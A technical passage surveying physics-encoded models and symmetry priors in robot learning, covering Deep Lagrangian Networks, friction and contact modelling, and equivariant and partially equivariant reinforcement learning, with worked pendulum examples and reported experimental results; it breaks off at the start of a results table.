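Lutter, Ritter and Peters (2019), in *Deep Lagrangian Networks*, introduced one of the best-known physics-encoded models, usually shortened to DeLaN. It relies on Lagrangian mechanics, which derives equations of motion from energies. The *Lagrangian* is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, $\mathcal L = T - V$. For the frictionless pendulum, $T = \tfrac12 I\dot\theta^2$ and $V = -G\cos\theta$. The Euler-Lagrange equation states that

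$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\dot\theta} - \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta} = u$$

The first term equals $I\ddot\theta$ and the second contributes $G\sin\theta$, so the result is the familiar equation $I\ddot\theta + G\sin\theta = u$.

For a machine with several joints, let $q$ be the list of joint positions and $\tau$ the list of torques. The kinetic energy is $\tfrac12\dot q^\top M(q)\,\dot q$, where the *mass matrix* $M(q)$ describes how strongly the machine resists acceleration of its joints in a given pose. The same recipe gives

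$$M\ddot q + \dot M\dot q - \tfrac12\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial q}\,\dot q^\top M\dot q\Big)^{\!\top} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial q} = \tau$$

The first term is the torque needed to accelerate the joints. The middle two are the Coriolis and centrifugal torques, which moving joints exert on each other, and the last is the torque needed to hold the joints up against gravity.

An engineer would work out $M$ and $V$ from the machine's dimensions and weights. DeLaN uses neural networks to represent them as functions of $q$. (The original version had a network output the gravity torque directly. Later versions output $V$, which guarantees that the gravity torque comes from an energy.)

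An unconstrained network could output a mass matrix that gives some motions negative kinetic energy. DeLaN prevents this by having the network output a lower-triangular matrix $L$ and setting $M = LL^\top$. With two joints,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0\\ b & c\end{pmatrix},\qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} a^2 & ab\\ ab & b^2+c^2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the kinetic energy is $\tfrac12\big[(a\dot q_1 + b\dot q_2)^2 + (c\,\dot q_2)^2\big]$. A sum of squares is never negative, and as long as $a$ and $c$ are positive, this one is zero only when both joints are still. The network keeps them positive by passing its diagonal outputs through a function that cannot go below zero and adding a small constant. A matrix with this property, called positive definite, also has an inverse, which the model needs in order to compute accelerations from torques.

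Training uses recorded positions, velocities, accelerations and motor torques. For each record, the networks output $M$ and $V$, the formula turns them into a predicted torque, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference from the torque the motors applied. In *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models*, Lutter and Peters (2021) also penalize the squared error in the predicted acceleration. No sensor measures the mass matrix or the energy, but the networks learn them because few other combinations fit the torques across many different motions. Most robots measure only position, and computing acceleration from position readings amplifies their noise, so the data need filtering first.

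The main benefit of this design is that $M$ and $V$ depend only on position, while the formula supplies the effect of speed. Doubling every joint's speed quadruples the Coriolis and centrifugal torques. DeLaN predicts this increase correctly even when trained only on slow motions, provided its mass matrix is accurate. An ordinary network has to learn it from examples of fast motion.

*Hamiltonian networks*, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, are closely related to Lagrangian networks. They learn the machine's total energy $\mathcal H(q,p)$ as a function of position $q$ and momentum $p = M\dot q$. The equations of motion are then $\dot q = \partial\mathcal H/\partial p$ and $\dot p = -\partial\mathcal H/\partial q + \tau$. Lutter and Peters found that the two kinds of network performed about equally well in simulation when each received the quantities it needs. They used only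 the Lagrangian version on real machines because robots rarely measure momentum, and computing it from velocity requires the mass matrix.

### Assuming more, or less, than a Lagrangian

Fitting $I$ and $G$ in the pendulum's equation is an example of *system identification*, which assumes more than DeLaN because the engineer must supply the machine's full equation. The constants apply at every position and speed, so the fitted model extrapolates very well. But least squares can return physically impossible values, such as negative masses, and for some machines it can determine only certain combinations of the constants.

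A designer can also keep a known equation and train a second model on the difference between the equation's predictions and the data. According to a survey by Piccinini and colleagues, Nguyen-Tuong and Peters did this in 2010 with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that falls back on a preset average where it has no data. They used the robot's rigid-body equation as that average, which makes the equation a soft prior. A neural network has no such fallback, so its corrections can be arbitrary far from the data. The survey also describes a 2023 model of a six-rotor drone that combines the rigid-body equations with learned terms for thrust and air resistance and needed only three minutes of training data.

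| Model | What the designer supplies | What the data determine | What the model cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equation | the machine's full equation | a few constants | any effect without a term in the equation |
| Lagrangian network | the laws of mechanics and suitable coordinates | mass matrix and potential energy at each position | friction and contact, unless the designer adds them |
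| Equation with learned correction | an approximate equation | the correction, and sometimes the constants | little, where there are data |
| Ordinary network | the choice of inputs | everything else | little, where there are data |

### What Lagrangian networks saved

The first DeLaN experiment used a simulated two-joint arm that traced letters. Each model started with random weights and learned while the arm moved. After training on 8 letters, DeLaN could trace all 20 in the set about as accurately as a controller that had the simulator's exact constants. An ordinary network of the same size strayed visibly from the letters after the same training.

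Lutter and Peters later measured how long a model's predictions stayed within about 5 degrees of the truth on a simulated two-link pendulum. With 100,000 training samples from across the state space, DeLaN's predictions stayed that accurate for 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for an ordinary network's. With 2,500 samples from letter drawing, which covers a much smaller range of motion, the figures were 2.3 and 1.8 seconds. DeLaN was more accurate with the same data, but these comparisons don't show how much more data the ordinary network would need to match its accuracy.

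The results on a real arm, the Barrett WAM, are less clear. Cables drive its joints, and rigid-body mechanics does not account for their stretching. In 2019 Lutter and colleagues found that an ordinary network followed the training motions more accurately than DeLaN, but lost accuracy much faster when the arm repeated them at higher speed. In 2021 Lutter and Peters trained the models offline on about 200 seconds of data from the same kind of arm, and the ordinary network also performed better at the higher speeds. They attribute this result to the cables and the position sensors, which sit on the motor side and cannot detect slack. In both studies, a fixed equation with constants from the manufacturer's data lost the least accuracy as speed increased.

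*Deep Lagrangian Networks for end-to-end learning of energy-based control* (Lutter, Listmann and Peters, 2019) reports a clearer success on real hardware. One test used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a rod swings freely from the arm's end. The controller is a version of the energy rule for the simple pendulum, so it needs a model that can compute energy. DeLaN, extended with friction terms, learned from 120 seconds of data and succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts. A model using the manufacturer's constants succeeded in all 30. A model using constants fitted by regression never succeeded, because the fitted mass was too low and the controller put in too little energy. On a cart-pole, a cart that balances a rod, all three models succeeded every time, with DeLaN learning from 240 seconds of data.

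Two minutes of data is very little, but the controller that collected it used the manufacturer's model and could already swing up the rod. The figure therefore includes only the data needed to fit a model, not the data needed to discover how to do the task. The study also lacks a comparison with an ordinary network, because such a network does not compute energy. On the real machines, the constants fitted by regression predicted accelerations better than the manufacturer's constants, but a controller using them still failed to swing up the Furuta pendulum.

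In 2023, Ramesh and Ravindran tested a reinforcement learning algorithm that used a Lagrangian network to model the dynamics and trained its policy on motion simulated with the fitted model. Piccinini and colleagues report that the algorithm performed better and needed less data on a pendulum, a cart-pole and an acrobot than the same method with an ordinary network. They note that most tests of Lagrangian models have used machines with few joints, and that work on walking robots is only beginning.

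### Whether energy conservation explains the gains

A Lagrangian network differs from an ordinary one in several ways, so its advantage need not come from conserving energy. In Lutter and Peters's comparison, both networks predicted acceleration and used a numerical integrator to compute the next state, so that design choice cannot explain why their Lagrangian network, DeLaN, did better in simulation.

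They also tested a network that outputs the whole Lagrangian as a single number. It obeys the Euler-Lagrange equation and conserves energy as DeLaN does, but its mass matrix need not be positive definite. With 100,000 samples, its average error in the predicted change of state was 21, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary network and 0.00004 for DeLaN. In a few states the implied mass matrix was nearly singular, which made the predicted accelerations enormous. Its long predictions still stayed accurate longer on average than the ordinary network's, at 3.6 seconds compared with 2.5. The Lagrangian form therefore seems to help, but much of DeLaN's reliability comes from the $LL^\top$ construction.

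The advantage can also disappear when the learner works from camera images, because the physics applies to joint angles and speeds, which the learner must then infer. Lutter and Peters cite a 2021 benchmark by Botev and colleagues in which physics-based networks were not necessarily better in this setting than an ordinary network that also modelled continuous motion.

### A pendulum that never slows down

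Suppose the rod's mass and length are both 1, so that $I = 1$ and $G = 9.8$, and the bearing resists motion with a torque of 0.1 times the speed. The true equation is

$$\ddot\theta + 0.1\,\dot\theta + 9.8\sin\theta = u$$

With the motor off, small swings shrink in proportion to $e^{-0.05t}$, whereas a model that conserves energy predicts no decay. After 20 seconds, the swings are down to 37% of their original size, and the energy, which is proportional to the square of that size, is down to 14%.

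The missing friction term is easy to overlook. In small swings, the largest friction torque is only about 3% of the largest gravity torque, so a frictionless model predicts the next twentieth of a second almost perfectly. But the error builds up over a longer motion. If a planner uses this model to give the hanging rod just enough speed to coast to the top, the real rod stops about 28 degrees short.

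Extra data cannot correct the model, because its form makes it predict the same acceleration at a given angle and motor torque whichever way the rod is moving. This is because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed. On the real pendulum, friction always opposes the motion, so at 1 radian per second the accelerations in the two directions differ by 0.2. The model must therefore be wrong by at least 0.1 in one direction, whatever mass matrix and potential energy it learns. If the data cover both directions equally, adding more only moves the prediction closer to the midpoint between the two accelerations. Data from one direction alone are more misleading, because the learned potential energy can account for much of the friction's effect, and the model then fits the data well but predicts poorly when the rod swings back.

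The remedy is to add a torque of $-d\,\dot\theta$ with $d \ge 0$. This term changes sign with the direction of motion and removes energy at the rate $d\,\dot\theta^2$, so it can never add energy. It introduces only one unknown, which the learner could find from two noise-free measurements. If the swing shrinks to 37% in 20 seconds, then $d = 2I/20 = 0.1$.

The new term, $-d\,\dot\theta$, is also an assumption. Dry friction between solid surfaces has a roughly constant size and reduces every swing by the same angle. If dry friction had reduced the swing to 37% of its original size in 20 seconds, the rod would stop about 12 seconds later. A model with $-d\,\dot\theta$, fitted to the same two measurements, predicts that the rod is still swinging at 14% after 40 seconds.

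Real drives often combine several kinds of friction. For their energy controller, Lutter and colleagues used a formula with constant friction, friction proportional to speed, and extra resistance near standstill. The real cart-pole's gear drive sticks, so the motor can push without moving the cart. DeLaN learned to predict zero acceleration under non-zero torque, which neither of the fixed equations could do, but it needed good starting values for the friction constants.

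A designer who doesn't know the form of the friction can model it with another neural network. Lutter and Peters warn that this network may learn the entire dynamics by itself and leave the energies unused, which would make the model equivalent to an ordinary network. They recommend penalizing the size of its output.

### Contact and impact

Contact is harder to add than joint friction. A robot's foot changes speed almost instantly when it hits the floor, and the force depends on where the two surfaces meet. The Euler-Lagrange equation can include contact forces, but the model must then specify which points are touching and how a force at each point acts on the joints.

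Lutter and Peters reviewed two 2021 attempts to add contact to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian networks. One handled perfectly elastic collisions between circles and needed every training sample to be labeled with whether the objects were touching. The other used a physics simulator to detect collisions, which requires knowing the shapes of all the parts and how they connect. An engineer with that information could write down the equations and fit their constants directly, and nobody had shown that a physics-based network would do better. Lutter and Peters concluded that no general method existed for several simultaneous contacts between complicated shapes. Ordinary networks can learn contact from data without contact labels or knowledge of the parts' shapes and connections.

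Two later models in the survey by Piccinini and colleagues use a Lagrangian network to estimate contact forces, one under the feet of a simulated quadruped and the other on a real robot arm. The survey still describes contact-rich motion as an open challenge for other kinds of physics-encoded models.

Sticking contact causes a further problem for models that predict torque from motion. If a joint does not move, any torque below the sticking limit is consistent with the data, so the correct answer is a range of torques. A model trained to give a single torque will output a value in that range that depends on which torques were in the training data.

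### When only part of the equation is known

An engineer may know some entries of an equation exactly and others not at all. Near the upright position, the frictionless pendulum is almost linear. If $\varphi$ is the angle from upright, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\varphi\\ \dot\varphi\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ G/I & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\varphi\\ \dot\varphi\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1/I\end{pmatrix}u$$

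The top row is just the definition of speed as the rate of change of angle, so it holds for every pendulum. Only $G/I$ and $1/I$ depend on the particular machine, so the other four of the six entries can be filled in without data.

In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Incomplete System Dynamics*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) build such a partly known equation into the policy. The known entries stay fixed, and the unknown ones begin as guesses. For any guess, a standard formula from control theory gives the best linear controller. The formula is differentiable, so the learner can calculate how a small change in a guess would change the action, and therefore the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then adjust the guesses to increase the reward, while a separate network corrects the action where the linear equation is inaccurate. Wang and colleagues report that their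 method needed much less data than standard algorithms in simulation and also worked on a real ground vehicle.

The learner adjusts its guesses to increase the reward, so they may not converge to the machine's physical constants. A guess that is too high can compensate for an error elsewhere. This does no harm on the original task, but the guesses may be of little use on a different one. The fixed entries are also a hard prior, so if the bearing has friction, the zero in the lower right corner stays wrong and only the correction network can compensate for it.

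Partial knowledge can also cover some states and not others. Suppose a pendulum's states and actions are divided into 50 angle bins, 50 speed bins and 10 torques, and the pendulum follows its equation except in the 5 angle bins where a rubber bumper touches the rod. The learner can compute the transitions for 22,500 of the 25,000 state-action pairs and needs data only for the other 2,500. It then applies the Bellman backup to all of them. The saving depends on knowing where the bumper begins. If the rod touches it one bin earlier than the designer thought, the learner will keep using the wrong equation in that bin unless it checks its supposedly known transitions against the data.

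### Using the equation to train the policy

Knowledge of mechanics can also help a learner improve its policy without fitting a dynamics model, for example through the derivatives of a known equation. A model-free learner that simulates 100 time steps sees only the rewards that followed its actions. If the equation is differentiable, the learner can also calculate how each of the 100 actions affected the total reward, and so which way to change each one. *Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems*, by Tomasetto, Botteghi and colleagues (2026), uses this idea for navigation through simulated unsteady flows. Over long periods the derivatives can become enormous or vanish, so the method calculates them over short windows and trains a network to estimate the effect on later rewards. In the paper's experiments, the method needed less data than leading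 model-free algorithms, but it requires a differentiable simulation of the whole environment.

Another way is to structure the policy network like a calculation from mechanics. *Articulated-Body Dynamics Network* (Shin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) bases its network, ABD-Net, on a standard algorithm for computing how forces accelerate a chain of links. The algorithm starts at the hands and feet and works inwards. Each link passes its inertia to the next, minus the part that the joint between them allows to move freely. This is why a bucket that swings from a person's hand is easier to jerk sideways than one strapped to the arm. ABD-Net passes learned numbers inwards in the same order and with a similar subtraction, but it contains no actual masses.

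Shin's group compared ABD-Net with five other policy networks of similar size, using the same training algorithm. On simulated humanoid and hopping tasks, it reached a normalised final score of 0.97, against 0.73 for a network that knew only which links were connected and 0.56 for an ordinary network. It also learned faster on most tasks, though not on the simplest ones. The paper shows this in learning curves but does not report how many samples the method saved. Each training run took four to six times as long as with an ordinary network, or about twice as long with a later implementation. ABD-Net policies trained in simulation also controlled two real robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Go2 quadruped, but the group did not test the other networks on hardware.

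In one experiment, the researchers replaced the subtraction with an unconstrained matrix and removed the training penalty that keeps the network close to the original algorithm. On most tasks, the simplified network learned about as well as the full one. But when they made the humanoid's torso 1.5 to 2 times as heavy without retraining, the full network kept 91% of its performance and the simplified one kept 60%. The details borrowed from mechanics seem to help more with handling a changed body than with learning quickly.

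Chandra, Mohan and colleagues use a penalty instead. In *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026), they describe PIPER, which trains a small network $\Phi$ to predict acceleration from the state $s$ and the action $a$, a set of joint torques. It reads the mass matrix $M$ from the simulator, along with the combined torque $b$ from gravity, Coriolis effects and contact. It then penalises the policy according to the squared size of

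$$r = M\,\Phi(s,a) + b - a$$

In the reported tests, the penalty substantially reduced the number of steps needed. When a simulated seven-joint arm reached for a target, SAC, a standard model-free algorithm, took 24,250 steps to reach 95% success without the penalty and 13,250 with it. When the arm pushed a block, a different baseline took 420,000 steps without the penalty and 310,000 with it. Each figure comes from five runs, and the method added 15 to 20% to the training time. The equations came from the same simulator that generated the data, so these tests could not measure the effect of wrong equations. Chandra and colleagues list a mismatch between the simulator and a real robot as an open problem.

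It is also doubtful that the penalty works by ruling out impossible motions, as the paper suggests. If the policy's torques drive the joints directly, as the paper assumes, the simulated motion satisfies $M\ddot q + b = a$ for every action. Substituting this into the penalty gives $r = M(\Phi - \ddot q)$, which is the prediction error of $\Phi$ multiplied by the mass matrix. A perfect $\Phi$ would therefore make the penalty zero for every torque. The penalty may instead steer the policy away from actions that $\Phi$ predicts poorly, which are probably ones the learner has rarely tried. The loss for the reaching task also includes the distance between the gripper and the target, which is information about the goal, not mechanics. The paper does not test these components separately, so it is unclear how much of the 45% saving in the reaching task comes from physics.

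## Assuming symmetry

An engineer who cannot write down a machine's equations may still know that some situations are copies of each other. A robot that can pick up a mug whose handle points north should be able to pick it up when the handle points east by rotating the same movement 90 degrees. An ordinary neural network has to learn the two cases more or less separately, because the camera images differ pixel by pixel. A learner that assumes the symmetry treats them as one case and needs less data. But if the symmetry is false, the learner will apply what it learned in one situation to another where it is wrong.

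### Symmetry in a decision process

The pendulum has a mirror symmetry. If the angle, speed and torque all change sign, both sides of $I\ddot\theta + G\sin\theta = u$ change sign too, so the equation still holds, and the reward $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ stays the same. Each of the 25,000 state-action pairs therefore has a mirror image with the same Q-value, and the learner needs data on only 12,500 of them. Joint friction breaks conservation of energy but preserves this symmetry, because the friction torque also changes sign. A stop on one side of the rod, or a motor that pushes harder in one direction, would break the symmetry.

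A set of transformations forms a *group* if applying one after another always gives a member of the set, and if some member undoes each one. The four quarter-turns of a square are an example. Let $gs$ and $ga$ be the state and action after a transformation $g$. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, define a *group-invariant* decision process as one in which every $g$ in the group satisfies

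$$r(gs,ga) = r(s,a),\qquad P(gs'\mid gs,ga) = P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Both the physics and the reward have to be symmetric. A robot rewarded for putting parts in the left-hand bin does not have a mirror-symmetric task, even if its arm is symmetric.

From these two conditions it follows that

$$Q^\star(gs,ga) = Q^\star(s,a),\qquad \pi^\star(gs) = g\,\pi^\star(s)$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy. To prove the first equation, write the Bellman equation for the transformed pair and relabel the next states and actions. This turns it into the Bellman equation for the original pair, which has only one solution, so the two values must be equal. The second equation follows because the best action in $gs$ is then the transformed version of the best action in $s$. The Q-function is *invariant*, meaning that the transformation leaves its output unchanged. The policy is *equivariant*, which means that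 transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way.

### How one experience counts several times

The simplest way to use a symmetry is *data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of each experience to the training data. The network must learn the symmetry from these copies, and usually learns it only approximately. Another option is to move every state to a standard position before the network receives it, then reverse the change on the chosen action. For example, the image can be rotated until the goal is at the top, and the action rotated back.

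An *equivariant network* has the symmetry built into its structure. For the pendulum, take any network $f$ that maps a state to a torque, and use the policy

$$\pi(s) = \tfrac12\big[f(s) - f(-s)\big]$$

Whatever the weights of $f$, this policy satisfies $\pi(-s) = -\pi(s)$, so the symmetry is a hard prior. A training step that raises the torque in one state lowers it by the same amount in the mirror-image state, so one experience trains the policy in both. Equivariant image networks impose symmetry in a similar way in every layer. A layer for quarter-turns can apply each filter in four orientations. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the four sets of responses turn with it and swap places, so the network does not need to learn the effect of a turn.

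The designer has to specify how each part of the action transforms. Wang, Walters and Platt used a simulated robot arm with a depth image taken from above and centred on the gripper. When the image rotates, the gripper's horizontal movement must rotate with it, but the change in height, the turn of the wrist and the opening of the fingers stay the same. In one test, they trained the policies with objects in a fixed orientation and then tested them with random orientations. The equivariant policy succeeded, and none of the ordinary networks did.

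### How much data a symmetry saves

In theory, the saving is proportional to the size of the symmetry group. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, apply a standard sample-complexity bound to a reduced problem that counts each set of equivalent states once. For a ring of $N$ cells that looks the same after any of its $N$ rotations, the bound falls by a factor of $N$. In their general theorem, they claim further savings from merging actions and next states, but they appear to count the same symmetry more than once. A group of four rotations, for example, can merge at most four state-action pairs into one.

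They tested the idea with a game on such a ring. Each cell other than the goal has a 70% chance of holding a mine, and the agent moves one or two cells at a time in either direction. The goal's position changes each game. One learner received the ring as it was, while the other received it rotated so that the goal was always in the first cell. Both used the same kind of network and the same algorithm. The table shows the average number of steps each needed over ten runs.

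| Cells in the ring (also the group size) | Ordinary learner | Learner with rotated ring | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | none |
| 10 | 485 | 405 | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 times |
| 30 | 3,016 | 997 | 3.0 times |
| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 | 4.6 times |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 times |

Up to 35 cells, the saving is much smaller than the group size, probably because an ordinary network already generalises between similar states, an effect the theory ignores. At 40 cells, the saving is twice the group size. But the ordinary learner needed nearly 30 times as many steps for 40 cells as for 35, which suggests it could barely learn the game at that size. The figure of 82 is therefore a poor guide to other tasks.

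The benefit also grew with difficulty on Rubik's cubes, where rotating the whole cube to any of its 24 orientations leaves the puzzle unchanged. Mazouz and colleagues found almost no difference on the standard cube, where all methods solved about 99% of scrambles. On a cube with five squares along each edge, a learner that rotated every cube to a standard orientation solved 84%, compared with 43% for an ordinary learner. An equivariant network solved 81%, so most of the gain seems to come from the symmetry itself rather than from how the designer builds it in.

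Some of the clearest savings come from grasping. In *On Robot Grasp Learning Using Equivariant Models* (2023), a simulated arm learned to pick objects out of a cluttered tray. After 150 attempts, the equivariant learner did at least as well as every baseline did after 1,500, including baselines that trained on rotated copies of their data. The method had several other improvements, but replacing its equivariant layers with ordinary ones hurt performance most. On a physical arm, 600 attempts took about an hour and a half and gave a 95% success rate on the easier set of new objects, while the two baselines reached 83% and 62%. However, each grasp was a separate one-step task, so the learner never had to plan ahead.

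In *On-Robot Learning With Equivariant Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) trained a physical arm on tasks with several steps. The arm learned to pick up a block in 2,000 training steps, or about 45 minutes, and then succeeded in all 50 test attempts. Learning to put a block in a bowl took 4,000 training steps, or 2 hours 40 minutes, and the arm then succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts. FERM, an earlier method for learning on real robots, learned block picking much more slowly. When grasping from clutter, FERM was ahead early on but did not reach a good final policy.

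These tasks look the same after a turn through any angle, but in simulation Wang and colleagues got better results from a network with only quarter-turns and reflections built in than from one with every rotation. They suspect that a finite group allows a more informative kind of hidden layer, in which the network keeps a separate response for each transformation. Adding randomly rotated copies of the data covered the angles in between and improved the results further.

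### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

Real tasks often lack the exact symmetry that a designer builds in. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, distinguish three cases:

- *Correct equivariance*: the transformed inputs also occur in the task, and the right answers transform as the network assumes.
- *Incorrect equivariance*: some transformed inputs occur in the task, but their right answers are different from what the network assumes.
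- *Extrinsic equivariance*: the transformed inputs never occur in the task.

Digit recognition provides an example of each. Suppose a network has to give the same answer when an image is rotated by 180 degrees. This constraint is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 upside down, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit. The example comes from *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which defines the three terms separately for each input, so a single task can contain all of them.

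Incorrect equivariance forces the network to make mistakes, but extrinsic equivariance doesn't necessarily do so, because the network's outputs for images it will never receive don't matter.

### How a false symmetry limits accuracy

The 2022 paper on latent symmetry includes an experiment in which the limit is easy to calculate. The network received two pictures of the same three coloured ducks, the second rotated by one of eight multiples of 45 degrees, and had to identify the rotation. Its answer never changed when both pictures were rotated together, which is normally correct. The researchers then added a rule that broke the symmetry. If the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one in the first picture, the correct answer became the opposite rotation, so 45 degrees clockwise became 45 degrees anticlockwise.

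Turns of 0 and 180 degrees are their own opposites, so the rule makes no difference to two of the eight turns. For each of the other six, rotating both pictures puts the yellow duck on the left in half the orientations and on the right in the other half. Half the orientations therefore need one answer and half need the opposite, but the network has to give the same answer to all of them. It can be right at most half the time, and its overall accuracy cannot exceed

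$$\tfrac14\times 1 + \tfrac34\times\tfrac12 = 62.5\%$$

Wang and colleagues found that the network's measured accuracy matched this limit, while an ordinary network did better. More data cannot raise the limit. The same calculation gives the limit for any classification task. Inputs that the network must treat alike form a group, and the limit is the share of all inputs whose right answer is the most common one in their group.

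For printed digits, a network that ignores half-turns can classify at most half of the 6s and 9s correctly, which limits its overall accuracy to 90%. In the 2023 study, a network that also ignored quarter-turns and reflections reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. It slightly exceeded the limit because in some fonts a 9 is not exactly an upside-down 6. A flipped 2 can also look like a 5, so the network did worse on handwritten 2s and 5s too, which a designer who considered only 6s and 9s would not have expected.

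A wrong symmetry assumption can do much more harm in reinforcement learning. In another experiment from the 2022 paper, the researchers randomly flipped the camera image at every step without flipping the robot's workspace. The right action stayed the same, but the equivariant policy had to flip its action whenever the image flipped. It learned almost nothing, while an ordinary network still learned a useful policy.

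### When an inexact symmetry helps

A tilted camera is a more common problem than a randomly flipped image. When a camera views a table at an angle, rotating the objects is not the same as rotating the image. Rotating the image by 90 degrees would show the table standing on its side, which never happens, so the symmetry is extrinsic. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that an equivariant learner outperformed all of their baselines on five simulated manipulation tasks with such a camera. As they lowered the camera from directly overhead to 15 degrees above the table, the learner's results got worse, most sharply below 30 degrees.

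They also compared equivariant and ordinary versions of a leading image-based algorithm on seven standard control tasks, including a pendulum and an acrobot. The floor had a checked pattern and the background had random stars, so the images were never exactly symmetric. The equivariant version learned faster on all seven. This may be because features that help a network recognise a rotated image also help it recognise a rotated object. In the duck experiment, training an ordinary network on rotated images that could never occur made it nearly as accurate as the equivariant one.

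The 2023 theory shows that extrinsic symmetry can also do harm. Take four points in space, where the first two points are circles and the last two are crosses:

$$(0,0,1),\quad (1,1,1),\quad (0,1,-1),\quad (1,0,-1)$$

The third coordinate separates the circles from the crosses perfectly. Suppose the classifier has to ignore the sign of that coordinate. None of the points has its mirror image in the data, so the symmetry is extrinsic and no two correct labels conflict. But the classifier can now use only the first two coordinates, which place the circles at opposite corners of a square and the crosses at the other two. No straight line separates them, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four points right. A more flexible classifier could still get all four, but it would have to learn a harder rule.

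Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a robot that learned by imitation. The robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the table had different shades of grey, so the mirror image of a scene never occurred. A mirror-symmetric network could tell left from right only by learning which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network, which could use position directly.

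As a rule of thumb, an extrinsic symmetry seems to hurt when it hides an easy clue. No theory yet predicts whether it will help or hurt in a given task. The limits for incorrect symmetry are more precise, but calculating them requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs.

### How one obstacle affects the whole grid

Many tasks are symmetric in most places but not all. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with an agent that must reach a goal in a square grid. The state consists of the positions of the agent and the goal. In an empty grid, the task is the same after any quarter-turn about the centre. If a fixed obstacle blocks the upward move from one cell, that move fails, but its three rotated versions still succeed.

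An equivariant learner has to treat these four moves as one. If it tries them equally often, it will estimate that the move succeeds three times out of four. The total variation distance between this estimate and the truth is 0.75 at the obstacle and 0.25 at each of the three rotated positions, where nothing blocks the move.

The Bellman backup then spreads the error further, because the value of each state depends on the values of the states that follow it. If the learner overrates the blocked cell, it also overrates the cells from which the agent can reach it, and so on. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the error in the reward at a state-action pair, $\epsilon_P$ the total variation distance between the true and the averaged transitions, and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible size of a value. Chang and colleagues show that the error in a single backup is at most

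$$\delta(s,a) = \epsilon_R(s,a) + 2\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P(s,a)$$

By the same reasoning as in the simulation lemma, the error in the optimal Q-values anywhere in the grid is at most

$$\frac{\max_{s,a}\delta(s,a)}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the worst backup can grow to an error of 1 in value. Like the simulation lemma's bound, this one is loose. For a blocked move, with rewards between $-1$ and 1, it comes to nearly 15,000, although two values can never differ by more than 200. But it shows why an error in one place can affect values everywhere.

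Chang's group also showed the spread directly. They computed the optimal values in a grid with obstacles, then rotated the goal by 90 degrees while leaving the obstacles in place. Under perfect symmetry, each state would have had the same value as its rotated copy, but the values differed a lot around the obstacles and less well beyond them. An equivariant learner trained in this grid also chose some poor moves.

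### Dropping the symmetry where it fails

The remedy is to keep the symmetry where it holds and drop it elsewhere. The learner starts without a map of the obstacles, so it has to find where the symmetry fails. It trains two networks to predict the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Both can predict correctly where the symmetry holds. At an obstacle, the unconstrained network can learn that the move fails, while the equivariant one can only learn the average of the four moves.

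The difference between the two predictions is the *disagreement score*. In the grid, it is the total variation distance between them, which would ideally be 0.75 for the blocked move and 0 where the symmetry holds. The learner labels a state-action pair as broken if its score is unusually high, for instance more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. It then trains another network, the *gate* $\lambda(s,a)$, to predict these labels. The learner also has two Q-functions and combines them as

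$$Q(s,a) = (1-\lambda)\,Q_E(s,a) + \lambda\,Q_N(s,a)$$

where $Q_E$ is equivariant and $Q_N$ is unconstrained. In practice $\lambda$ is either 0 or 1, so the gate simply switches between them. For continuous actions, the learner has two policies as well, and a second gate selects the unconstrained one if any action in the current state looks broken.

This makes the symmetry a soft prior, because the data can override it one state-action pair at a time. With a perfect gate, the bound on the error in value falls to zero. But the bound depends on the worst pair at which the learner still relies on the symmetry, so a single missed obstacle can leave the bound as high as before. False alarms are less serious, since the learner only needs more data for the pairs it wrongly flagged. They are likely early in training, when the predictors may disagree because they are inaccurate. In the grid, the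 learner therefore waits at least 20,000 steps before training the gate.

### How well the gate works

Chang's group tested the method on a 15-by-15 grid with between 0 and 40 obstacles, training for 100,000 steps and averaging over five runs. They compared it with an ordinary learner, a strictly equivariant one and two approximately equivariant ones, which loosen the symmetry throughout the network instead of at particular states. One of these, RPP, mixes equivariant and unconstrained features in every layer.

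With no obstacles, the gated learner matched the strictly equivariant one. As the number of obstacles rose, the strictly equivariant learner deteriorated fastest, and the approximate methods did only slightly better than the ordinary learner. The gated learner did best at every number of obstacles, and its lead grew as more were added. It also did best when half of the obstacles became passable at a penalty of 0.5, which broke the symmetry of the reward. In another test, with 40 obstacles, moves went in the wrong direction 35% of the time. The strictly equivariant learner did reasonably well because it could sometimes get past an obstacle by chance, but the gated learner still did better.

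The results on simulated robots were more mixed:

| Task | Assumed symmetry | Training steps | Result of the gated learner |
|---|---|---|---|
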